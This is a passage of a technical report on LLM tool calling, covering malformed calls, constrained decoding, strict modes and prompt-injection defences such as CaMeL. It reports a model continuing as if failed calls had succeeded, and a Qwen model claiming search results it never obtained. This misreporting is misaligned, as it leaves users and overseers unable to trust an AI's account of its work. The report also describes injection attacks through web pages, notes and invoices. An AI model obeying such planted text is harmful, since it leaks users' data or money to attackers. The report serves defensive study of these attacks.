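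Ronacher suspects that training caused the problem. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has a simpler edit tool that takes one old string, one new string, a file path and an optional "replace_all" setting. He read Claude Code's compressed code and found that it tolerates many mistakes. It accepts alternative field names, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken character codes and silently drops fields it doesn't recognize. It also detects when call markup leaks into the visible text and prompts the model to retry.

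Suppose Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in Claude Code or something similar. A call with an extra field would still edit the file, the task would succeed, and the model would earn its reward, so training would do little to discourage extra fields. Ronacher also guesses that their names vary so much because the model may have learned that an edit can end with one optional setting. It has no trained name for such a setting in Pi's format, so it makes up a new one each time.

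The location of the errors offers some support for this. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's markup, but Ronacher believes from leaked fragments that it looks like XML, with a separate element for each argument. The model can write a simple string such as a file path directly in its element, but it has to write a list of edits as JSON, with every line of code escaped. The invented fields appear right after a long escaped string, when the model must either close the edit or add another field. The developer sees only the finished JSON object and wouldn't know that one argument was harder to write than another.

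This remains a hypothesis. Ronacher acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows what its training environments contain. The forgiving code is also ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic may have added it to handle errors its models were already making. A trained habit doesn't by itself explain why the errors vanish in a fresh conversation, or why removing old reasoning halves them. Invented fields are not new, since Roo Code was reporting them in April 2025, so an explanation would need to cover why they returned in newer models that are better at the task itself. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one in a forgiving scaffold and one in a scaffold that rejects every invalid call, and compare them on Pi's tool. Only a provider could run that test on Claude.

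If Ronacher is right, the claim that models do best in their trained format needs narrowing, because training would make a model reliable with its provider's own tools but worse with a tool that does the same job in a different shape. In *Better Models*, a comment on Ronacher's post of the same title, Willison (2026) asks whether scaffolds like Pi should now carry several edit tools and pick the one that suits the model. Claude's edit tool searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI trains its models on a patch format called apply_patch. Carrying both would probably work, but developers would again have to write special code for each model family and would lose some of the benefit of a common interface.

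### Models that copy their own broken calls

Pi at least receives a structured call that it can check and reject. Some Claude Code users report a worse failure, in which the markup itself is malformed and the parser finds no call.

edhiblemeer, in *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, describes this in long Japanese-language sessions on Windows. The opening tags of the calls turned into stray words such as "count" or "court", and the arguments spilled into the chat as plain text. The connections to the tools were fine. Once it began, the problem did not go away, and the model carried on as if every call had succeeded.

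edhiblemeer's explanation is that the model was imitating the broken calls in its own history. This is plausible. A call that the parser doesn't recognize stays in the conversation as ordinary text, in exactly the place where a correct call would have been. ReAct prompting depends on the same tendency to copy, and native training evidently doesn't remove it.

The remedies that worked for edhiblemeer are also consistent with imitation. The problem went away after rewinding the session to before the first broken call, or after replacing the history with a summary. Restarting Claude Code with the full history made it worse, because that brought the broken examples back. Imitation can explain why the failure persists, but something else must cause the first broken call. edhiblemeer reports that Opus 4.7 did not have the problem, and suspects a combination of Opus 4.8, Windows, long sessions and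 Japanese text in the arguments. An open bug report on Claude Code's GitHub page describes the same symptoms. All of this evidence comes from users observing their own sessions, and nobody seems to have tested the conditions one at a time.

Other failures can look similar. ACE Blog's *Fixing "The model's tool call could not be parsed" in Claude Code* investigates an error message that appears after the model has been reasoning for a long time, and concludes that the reasoning used up the output token limit, so the model never wrote the call. That user needs a larger limit or less reasoning, and deleting old calls from the history would not help much.

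### Whether newer models still do this

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Ronacher's explanation. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic presented Opus 4.8 as a fix for tool-calling failures in Opus 4.7 but disclosed no benchmark figures. The later complaints are compatible with that claim, because a new version can fix one kind of error and introduce another.

In August 2026, badly typed arguments were still reaching Claude Code, a scaffold built by the model's own provider. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.228~v2.1.229 Major Updates* (2026) describes a fix for a crash that occurred when a file path, command or search pattern in a tool call was not a string. Reopening the affected session could crash the program again. The fix doesn't identify which model wrote the arguments.

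The models in these reports are now being replaced. Anthropic (2026) deprecated the fast mode of Opus 4.8 on October 30, advising its users to move to Opus 5.5, and made Fable 5.2 the default Fable model on November 9. Ronacher had left the Fable line out of his tests because he worried that Anthropic might silently switch his requests to Opus. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of his test on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether the newer models still invent fields. A developer with a tool like Pi's can find out most easily by logging rejected calls separately for each model, ideally from long sessions, since short ones did not reveal the problem in Opus 4.8.

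## The case for enforcing the format during generation

In Ronacher's runs, strict mode stopped Claude from inventing fields for Pi's edit tool. Supporters of enforcement want to make malformed calls impossible to produce, rather than repair them afterwards. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. A model might instead write "two" or put the digit 2 in quotation marks. Anthropic promises that with strict mode on, there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls".

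A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then draws one token. Constrained decoding enforces the format by changing those probabilities before the draw.

### The algorithm

Suppose the search tool's schema forbids every field except the required "query". Valid arguments then always have the form `{"query": "..."}`.

Before generation starts, a program called a grammar engine compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which characters can come next in each. In the starting state, only an opening brace can come next. Inside the query text, almost any character can. After the closing quotation mark, only a closing brace can. (Real grammars usually allow some spaces as well.) The engine then repeats these steps for every token:

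1. From the current state, it finds the permitted tokens, which are those that could still lead to a valid output.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. In practice, it changes the token's raw score to minus infinity before the software converts scores into probabilities.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The sampler draws a token, and the engine advances the automaton through that token's characters.

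If p(v) is the model's probability for a permitted token v, the rescaled probability is

q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over all permitted tokens w).

In Pi's case, after finishing the "newText" string, the model might give a closing brace a probability of 0.8 and a comma 0.2. A comma can only introduce another field, and the schema has none left. The engine removes the comma, so the brace's probability rises to 1 and the model can't add a "requireUnique" field.

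The decoder also blocks the end-of-output token until the structure is complete. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any output ending with this token is valid, because the text after every step is the beginning of some valid output. The proof doesn't cover outputs cut off by a length limit.

The engine needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that its method works with any model that generates token by token, but not through services such as OpenAI's API, which did not expose those probabilities. A developer who uses a hosted model therefore can't add enforcement in the scaffold and depends on the provider for it.

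### Fitting tokens to a grammar

Grammars consist of symbols such as braces, field names and operators. Tokens are based on the statistics of ordinary text, so their boundaries rarely match those of the grammar's symbols. One token might contain both `{` and the quotation mark after it, and the word "query" might be split into `qu` and `ery`.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar for logical formulas with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model writes `b` and then `v`, the next token must continue one of those three names, but the parser hasn't advanced because it does so only when an operator is complete. The engine therefore also needs a lexer to track progress inside a symbol character by character.

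In the simplest design, the engine tests every token in the vocabulary against the grammar at every step. The reserved tokens in harmony are numbered above 200,000, so each token of output would take on the order of 200,000 tests.

Engines avoid most of this work in different ways. Outlines precomputes an index of the valid tokens for each state, so during generation it only has to look them up. This works well for an automaton with a fixed number of states, but such an automaton can't match brackets nested to any depth, because it can't track how many are open. That requires a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record what is still open. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) says Outlines also handles grammars that need one, but according to a footnote in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), calling the function for these grammars currently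 raises a "not implemented" error.

XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton. For each state, it determines in advance which tokens it can accept or reject without looking at the stack, and stores the results. This covers most of the vocabulary, so it has to check only a few tokens during generation. The token `}}`, for example, is valid only if at least two objects are open. A third engine, llguidance, computes the permitted tokens from scratch at each step, but arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the grammar rules out "se", the engine can skip "sea" and "search" as well.

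Once the engine has prepared the grammar, enforcing it adds little time to generation. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.69 milliseconds per token without a mask and 1.83 with one, a slowdown of 8%.

Preparing the grammar is the harder problem for agents, because the set of available tools can change with every request. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests that each offered a random selection from 1,908 tools. The engine could never reuse a whole grammar from an earlier request, but with 100 tools per request it could reuse about 80% of the grammar's parts. XGrammar-2 stores those parts separately and postpones some of the work until generation needs it. In function-calling tests, it prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while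 the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. Total response time stayed within 6% of the time for unconstrained generation. The engine's developers ran these comparisons, so the margin over competitors calls for some caution, but the low overhead is consistent with the figure from Dang and colleagues.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) also reports speeds close to unconstrained generation. Its method requires preprocessing for each combination of grammar and vocabulary, which is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the grammar often enough.

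### Free text until a tag appears

A grammar that applied from the first token would forbid an agent from explaining what it is about to do. Agents need to write freely, then follow a strict format for the call, and then perhaps write freely again:

```
I'll check. <function=search>{"query": "weather Oslo"}</function>
```

XGrammar-2 supports this with TagDispatch. The developer registers a list of opening tags, each with its own grammar. The engine starts in a free mode, where it permits ordinary text and checks for all the tags at once. When the model completes `<function=search>`, the engine switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments and closing tag, then returns to free mode after the closing tag. A conventional grammar can describe the same behaviour but becomes unwieldy. With 100 tags, the conventional version took 15.5 seconds to compile, compared with 2 seconds for TagDispatch.

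Tag-triggered enforcement solves part of the delimiter collision problem. If the query contains `</function>`, the engine is still inside a JSON string, so it treats those characters as text. But the parser that reads the finished output must also treat them as text.

Enforcement makes tags that the model only mentions more troublesome. If a user asks how the assistant searches and the model writes the opening tag as an illustration, the engine forces the model to complete a valid call. Without enforcement, the illustration might have been invalid JSON that the parser would reject. Using a reserved token as the opening tag should prevent most of these accidents, since the model can spell out the tag in ordinary tokens when only describing it.

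This mechanism ensures that any call the model starts is well formed, but it doesn't make the model open a tag. The output is still valid if the model writes that it will check the weather and then stops. A misspelled tag such as `<functoin=search>` also passes as ordinary text.

A serving stack can force a call by permitting only opening tags at the start of the output, but the model would then call a tool even when the user has just said thank you. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a different trigger for question answering. The model reasons freely, and when it produces the token that would end its output, the engine switches on a grammar for the final answer. One configuration also caps the free reasoning at 600 tokens. The trigger suits question answering because every question needs an answer, but an agent that stops without calling a tool may have finished,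 and the engine cannot determine whether it should have made a call.

Enforcement can even prevent the model from opening the tag. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated agents that stopped using their tools whenever the developer also required the final reply to follow a JSON schema. In SGLang, an open-source serving stack that was using XGrammar, they traced the cause to the reply's schema, which applied from the first token and required it to be an opening brace. The Qwen models begin tool calls with `<`, so they could not start one. The replies still matched the schema, but one Qwen model filled in a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had not run a search.

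JSON allows `<` inside a string, so Li, Zhang and Lv go too far when they write that the engine excludes it in every state. A tag written inside a string would still be part of the reply, not a call. They restored the calls by letting the agent use its tools first and applying the schema only to a later pass. Constrained decoding doesn't have to block tool calls, since a grammar can permit either a tool call or a JSON reply. Anthropic says developers can combine strict tool calls with a required reply format in the same request.

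### How masking distorts the model's choices

The engine removes tokens that can't lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid output from each remaining token. For example, suppose a grammar allows only "aa" and "bb", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "b" a probability of 0.1. The probability of another "a" after "a" is only 0.01, while the probability of another "b" after "b" is 1.

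Left alone, the model writes "aa" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "bb" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Everything else it writes is invalid. Among the valid outputs, the share of "aa" is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

With a mask, both letters are legal at the first step, so the model picks "a" 90% of the time. After "a", only another "a" is legal, so the engine raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. The model then writes "aa" 90% of the time, even though 92% of its valid outputs without the mask would have been "bb".

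| Output | No mask | With mask | Model's own valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| bb | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| invalid | 89.1% | 0% | – |

Something similar could happen in a real call. Suppose a weather tool accepts only "New Delhi" or "unsupported" as the city, and the user asks about New York. If the model starts with "New", it can only continue with "Delhi", so the scaffold receives a valid request for the wrong city.

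Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking never makes a correct, valid answer less likely than it would be in one unmasked attempt with the same prompt and reasoning. In the example, "bb" comes out 10% of the time with or without the mask, but the mask turns the 89.1% of outputs that would have been invalid into "aa". If "bb" was the right answer, errors that a parser would have caught now look like normal calls.

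This is a point in favour of the older approach of generating without a mask, discarding invalid outputs and trying again. That approach reproduces the model's own distribution exactly, provided that each attempt is a fresh draw. In the example, it would take about nine attempts on average and return "bb" 92% of the time. Dang and colleagues call it the simplest unbiased method, but it becomes impractical when valid outputs are very rare.

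In principle, the mask can also be corrected by multiplying each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish a valid output without the mask. That chance is 0.01 after "a" and 1 after "b", so the weights become 0.009 and 0.1, and the probability of "aa" falls back to 8%. For a real grammar, calculating that chance requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is infeasible.

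Özgü and colleagues estimate it instead. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record which ones are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. Averaged across their grammars, this made the gap between the masked distribution and the correct one, measured by KL divergence, four to five times smaller. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with an ordinary mask.

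Dang and colleagues generate several candidate outputs in parallel and favour those that look likely to finish well. On function-calling tasks, a Llama model with an ordinary mask and two candidates was correct 68.2% of the time. With 16 candidates and a model that looks ahead, accuracy rose to 71.5%, but each token took about three times as long as in unconstrained generation. Few developers would accept that slowdown for that gain.

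The distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes. If the model puts 99.9% of its probability on permitted tokens at each step, rescaling changes very little. Enforcement should therefore work best with a format the model knows from training, or at least from its prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that enforcing a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt produced incoherent output. In their main tests, however, requesting a format reduced accuracy more than the mask did.

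### Strict modes

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition turns on constrained decoding for that tool's inputs. Anthropic says this also guarantees valid tool names, so the model can't call a tool that doesn't exist. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes the same setting for developers who use Claude through Google.

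OpenAI's strict mode can still return a refusal that doesn't match the schema, so a scaffold needs a way to handle one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the company's programming libraries convert a developer's data types into a supported schema, decode the reply, and parse refusals "if they arise".

AWS's *Structured output*, the guide for Amazon Bedrock, describes how the service processes a schema. Bedrock first checks the schema against the subset of the JSON Schema standard that it supports, and immediately returns an error if the schema uses an unsupported feature. It then compiles a new schema into a grammar, which may take a few minutes according to this version of the guide, though another version puts the limit at about 90 seconds. Bedrock keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours, so later requests avoid the wait. An agent whose schemas keep changing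 would face it repeatedly, and even 90 seconds is far longer than the 10 milliseconds reported for XGrammar-2.

Anthropic also supports only part of JSON Schema. These restrictions probably explain some of the trouble Roo Code had when Bedrock and OpenAI's strict mode rejected the schemas of outside tools. An immediate error is easy to notice, but the developer then has to simplify the schema and validate the removed rule in the scaffold's own code.

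### What a valid call can still get wrong

A grammar that offers several tools accepts a well-formed call to any of them, including the wrong one. It also accepts incorrect values. In its booking example, Anthropic claims that strict mode guarantees `passengers: 2`, but the schema requires only an integer, so 3 would also pass. In the Oslo example, a search for the weather in Bergen is also a valid call.

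*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* points out that a grammar written in advance can enforce a schema but can't require the output to reproduce the input. Strict mode can therefore ensure that Pi's "oldText" field contains a string, but not that the string matches the file.

The call may also be incomplete. An ordinary mask permits any token that could still lead to a valid output, even if that output would exceed the token limit. A model could keep opening braces and reach the limit before closing them. When Dang and colleagues limited JSON function calls to 128 tokens, only about 95% of outputs were valid under an ordinary mask. They know of no widely used engine, including OpenAI's API, that guarantees a valid output within a token limit.

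Their own method excludes any token that would leave too little room to finish. All of its outputs were valid, and it slowed generation by 10% instead of 8%. However, the content can still be incomplete. If the call saves a long program, the engine could force the string to end early and produce valid JSON that contains only half the program, which might be worse for a coding agent than an obvious error.

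Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes a 2024 comment, apparently from an OpenAI employee, that failures in strict mode are "rarer but more catastrophic". The model can get stuck in a loop, writing technically valid output without ever closing the object. The user may wait a minute for the request to reach its token limit, and the developer pays for the wasted tokens. The commenter still recommends strict mode in 99% of cases, but suggests turning it off for a very tricky schema if the developer prefers frequent failures that return quickly. Even in strict mode, the scaffold has to check why generation stopped, and it should discard any call that ended at the token limit.

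## The case for keeping authority outside the model's text

Correct syntax doesn't show the scaffold who caused a command. Suppose the search for the weather in Oslo returns a page on which a stranger has written that assistants should also forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. If the model follows this instruction, it may write a call that uses an existing tool, with arguments that match the schema and nothing for strict mode to correct.

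Supporters of the fourth view therefore want the scaffold to treat a model's output the way a web application treats text from an unknown visitor. The text may well be harmless, but permission to act on it has to come from something it can't change, such as a rule in ordinary code, a plan made earlier or a decision by the user.

Willison (2023) says in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that filtering out ready-made commands is the easy part. A scaffold can strip a search tag from a web page, but it can't reliably recognise every plain-English request that might lead the model to write the tag itself. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He also repeats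 a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email, for example, should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

### The comparison with SQL

Without parameterised queries, a shop's website might find a customer's orders by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a query in SQL, a language for querying databases:

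```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Bob'
```

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the first quotation mark closes the string early and the rest becomes part of the condition. That condition is true for every row, so the visitor sees everyone's orders. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes `customer = ?` and sends the name separately. The query's structure is already fixed, so the database treats whatever fills the slot as a value, including quotation marks and SQL keywords.

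A scaffold can use parameterised queries to keep a model's arguments separate from database commands, but a prompt has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. Developers can train models to tell the two apart, or mark the data, but David C expects such methods only to lower the risk of prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for an LLM.

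The alternative is to build the slot outside the model, by having ordinary code settle what the agent may do before untrusted text arrives.

### Limiting actions and arguments

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that trade some of an agent's flexibility for security. In the most restrictive, the model only picks from an allow-list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. An action can have typed blanks for the model to fill in. The model never receives what an action returns, so a poisoned web page can't influence it, but the model also can't read a forecast and decide what to do next.

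A looser design lets the model see tool results but fixes the list of calls in advance. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email.

Ordinary code can also check each argument against a rule, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. The timing of such restrictions matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to analyse agents that carry out a fixed plan. If an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool, an injected call can send the secret before the restriction applies. Removing the tool straight after the email is also too late if the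 model already holds private data from an earlier session.

Dongol proves that injected text can't cause leaks that the task itself wouldn't cause if every tool an injection could call is removed no later than the first untrusted read and never restored. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. It covers only leaks, so deleting the user's files would not count as a failure. A monitor that blocks every call is perfectly secure by this definition, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

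User approval can fail in a similar way. If the user approves sending one email, an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Having the user approve the exact recipient and text prevents this. However, Willison expects users to click "OK" without reading if the agent asks too often.

### A second model without tools

Argument checks don't help an agent that must read a stranger's email and act on it. For such agents, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller written in ordinary code passes values between them under names such as $VAR1.

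To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it and store it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the email or the summary, much as a parameterised query contains a question mark in place of a value. Willison allows one exception, in which the controller may reveal an answer to the privileged model after verifying that it belongs to a fixed set of categories.

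Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes applications more complicated to build and worse to use, and a single bug that forwards raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. He credits the paper on CaMeL, the design's best-known successor, with identifying another flaw. If the quarantined model has to extract an email address from a note, text in the note can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the requested document to the attacker, even though it never read the malicious text.

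### Following one task through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it keeps the two models but adds a record of where every value came from. Suppose the user writes, "Send the file Bob asked for to the address in his note." The planner, which is the privileged model, sees this sentence and descriptions of the available tools. From these it writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

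```
note = find_note(author="Bob")
name = quarantined_llm("Which file does Bob want?", note)
address = quarantined_llm("What is Bob's address?", note, schema=Email)
document = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. It fetches the note and attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to record the note's source and who may read it. The quarantined model reads the note and returns a file name and an address, which the schema requires to be in email format. Because both answers come from the note, the interpreter marks them as untrusted too.

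Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls the policy for send_email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect a call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. The policy could require that the recipient be trusted and allowed to read the attachment. If the address is in the user's address book and Bob has access to the file, the email goes out. If the address is unknown, the scaffold can ask the user.

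Now suppose someone has added a false address for Bob to the note. The quarantined model may well return that address, and it passes the schema. The program doesn't change, because the planner finished it before the note was opened. The policy detects that the recipient is unknown and came from an untrusted note, so it stops the call or prompts the user.

Bob's real address would meet the same obstacle if it weren't in the address book, because the policy depends on where a value came from and whether the user already trusts it, and these are the same in both cases. CaMeL can't use the address in the note without help, even though the user explicitly asked for it. Ordinary tasks like this one account for a large part of CaMeL's drawbacks.

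### Security against completed tasks

Researchers usually measure that drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, with attacks planted in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL but cites a different paper for the figure.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) provide better evidence in *The LLMbda Calculus*, because they reran CaMeL themselves on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models.

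| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

These runs contained no attacks. When Garby and colleagues added attacks, none succeeded with policies on. With policies off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. On this suite, the policies stopped very few attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Most of the protection came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would not normally be in the plan.

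These results don't show that developers can leave the policies out. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, whereas an attacker who knew the design would target values like Bob's address. Two of the five successful attacks came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, so the file again determined which tool ran. The figures are also rough, because with only 16 tasks the margins of error on the completion rates exceed 20 percentage points, and some attacked runs never finished. Garby and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system.

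Other systems show a similar pattern. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a planner writes the complete plan once, and the system checks every data flow in it before any tool runs. The checks cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero. They also cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected plans in which outside data fed into an important action, which many legitimate tasks require.

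Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft got better results with FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and hides a tool's result from the planner only when reading it would restrict later calls. A quarantined model can extract answers from the hidden data, and constrained decoding makes its output follow a schema. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same enforcement, it completed more tasks than a basic planner, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1. But the basic planner is heavily restricted as soon as it reads untrusted data, so this comparison doesn't show how much performance an agent loses by having policies at all.

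Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, came closest to avoiding the drop in task completion. Its planner first practises on artificial data, so it can use error messages to fix its program without seeing real untrusted text. The planner can also mark in advance that a specific untrusted value is acceptable for a specific action, a permission that the user's request about Bob's note implies. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Without the advance permissions, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with a Qwen model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo.

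They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips that line and never marks the flag as secret, although the flag reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't simply insert such a program, since the planner doesn't read untrusted text, but the planner could write one by accident. CaMeL also treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string, and a planner seems more likely to do that by accident.

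CaMeL is also slow. Tallam and Miller estimate that its second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. *ToolFence* (2026) found that an adapted version of CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on where the user's request comes from. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a messaging agent. The coordinator pasted a summary of database text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database became part of its plan, even though each agent had followed its own rules correctly.

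Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps each value's origin attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The average improvement over separate agents is tiny, but the constructed attack shows that securing each agent does not guarantee the security of the whole system. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss tended to shrink with stronger models.

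### Who writes the policies

Every tool needs rules that somebody has to write and maintain. Willison says that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking through such policies himself, and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. *CaMeLoT* adds that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run, such as a rule that every payment must eventually lead to a receipt.

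One reply is to write fewer rules. FIDES and SPA label data and apply general rules about which labels may reach which kinds of action. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express more, but that its security depends on each policy being correct. Tallam and Miller would instead vary the strictness of checks with the risk, letting read-only actions through after a basic check and requiring full approval only for irreversible ones. That should reduce approval requests, although they haven't tested it on CaMeL.

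### Tasks that resist planning

Some requests can't become a fixed list of calls. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner can't choose the tools until it knows what the tasks are, and it isn't allowed to read the data that contains them. Such requests are also dangerous for an ordinary agent. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action.

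Operating a computer by looking at the screen seems like the hardest case, because the agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this approach retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

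That is more than one might expect from a planner that never sees the screen, but it's a heavy loss for anyone who wants the work done. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could also make the agent click on it, because the plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues had no CaMeL policies to catch this, since a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

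### The right action with the wrong value

The fake cookie notice is one case of a broader objection, that a permitted action can carry a value the attacker chose. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent reads the invoice and sends the payment as it should, but the account number belongs to an attacker. This attack works even if the invoice contains no instructions. *PlanGuard* (2026) concedes the same weakness in a defence that compares each call with an isolated planner's expectations. For "Pay the bill in the email", that planner can confirm that the user wanted a payment but not which account should receive it.

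Tracking origins lets the scaffold block the payment, but then it must also refuse genuine invoices. In both of RANDORI's failures, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attack replaced the file's contents. Without its advance permissions, RANDORI blocked the attack but could no longer do the task. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was similar, and CaMeL's developers considered it outside what the system was meant to prevent.

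The scaffold could show the user the exact account number and amount before it pays, but this helps only if the user knows the right account number. For regular suppliers, it could compare the number with one the user saved earlier. The invoice's author can't edit that record, but the user won't have one for a new supplier.

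## Does a required format make models less accurate?

Nearly every scaffold asks the model to use some format so that a parser can read its calls. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that requiring a format makes models less accurate. In one of their comparisons, requiring JSON lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 27.3 percentage points, according to *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025). Others replied that the comparison was unfair, and the dispute has continued.

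It is hard to settle because a developer who switches to JSON can change several things at once. The prompt gains formatting instructions. The serving stack may start blocking tokens. The model may also lose the space in which it would have worked out the answer. Suppose it has to add up the sales of 48 tickets at $17 and 35 at $23, and the schema has a single field:

```
{"answer": 1621}
```

The model has to write the first digit of the total before it has written any of the arithmetic. A schema with a reasoning field in front lets it do the sum first:

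```
{"reason": "48 × 17 = 816. 35 × 23 = 805. 816 + 805 = 1621.",
 "answer": 1621}
```

Both outputs are valid JSON, and a grammar engine can enforce either. A model that gets the total wrong in the short version may have no trouble with JSON.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched the mask on and off, to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Ten models answered competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The required formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. The table shows average accuracy across the three tests, with the models' separate thinking mode off.

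| Model | Free text | Change when asked for a format | Change when also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
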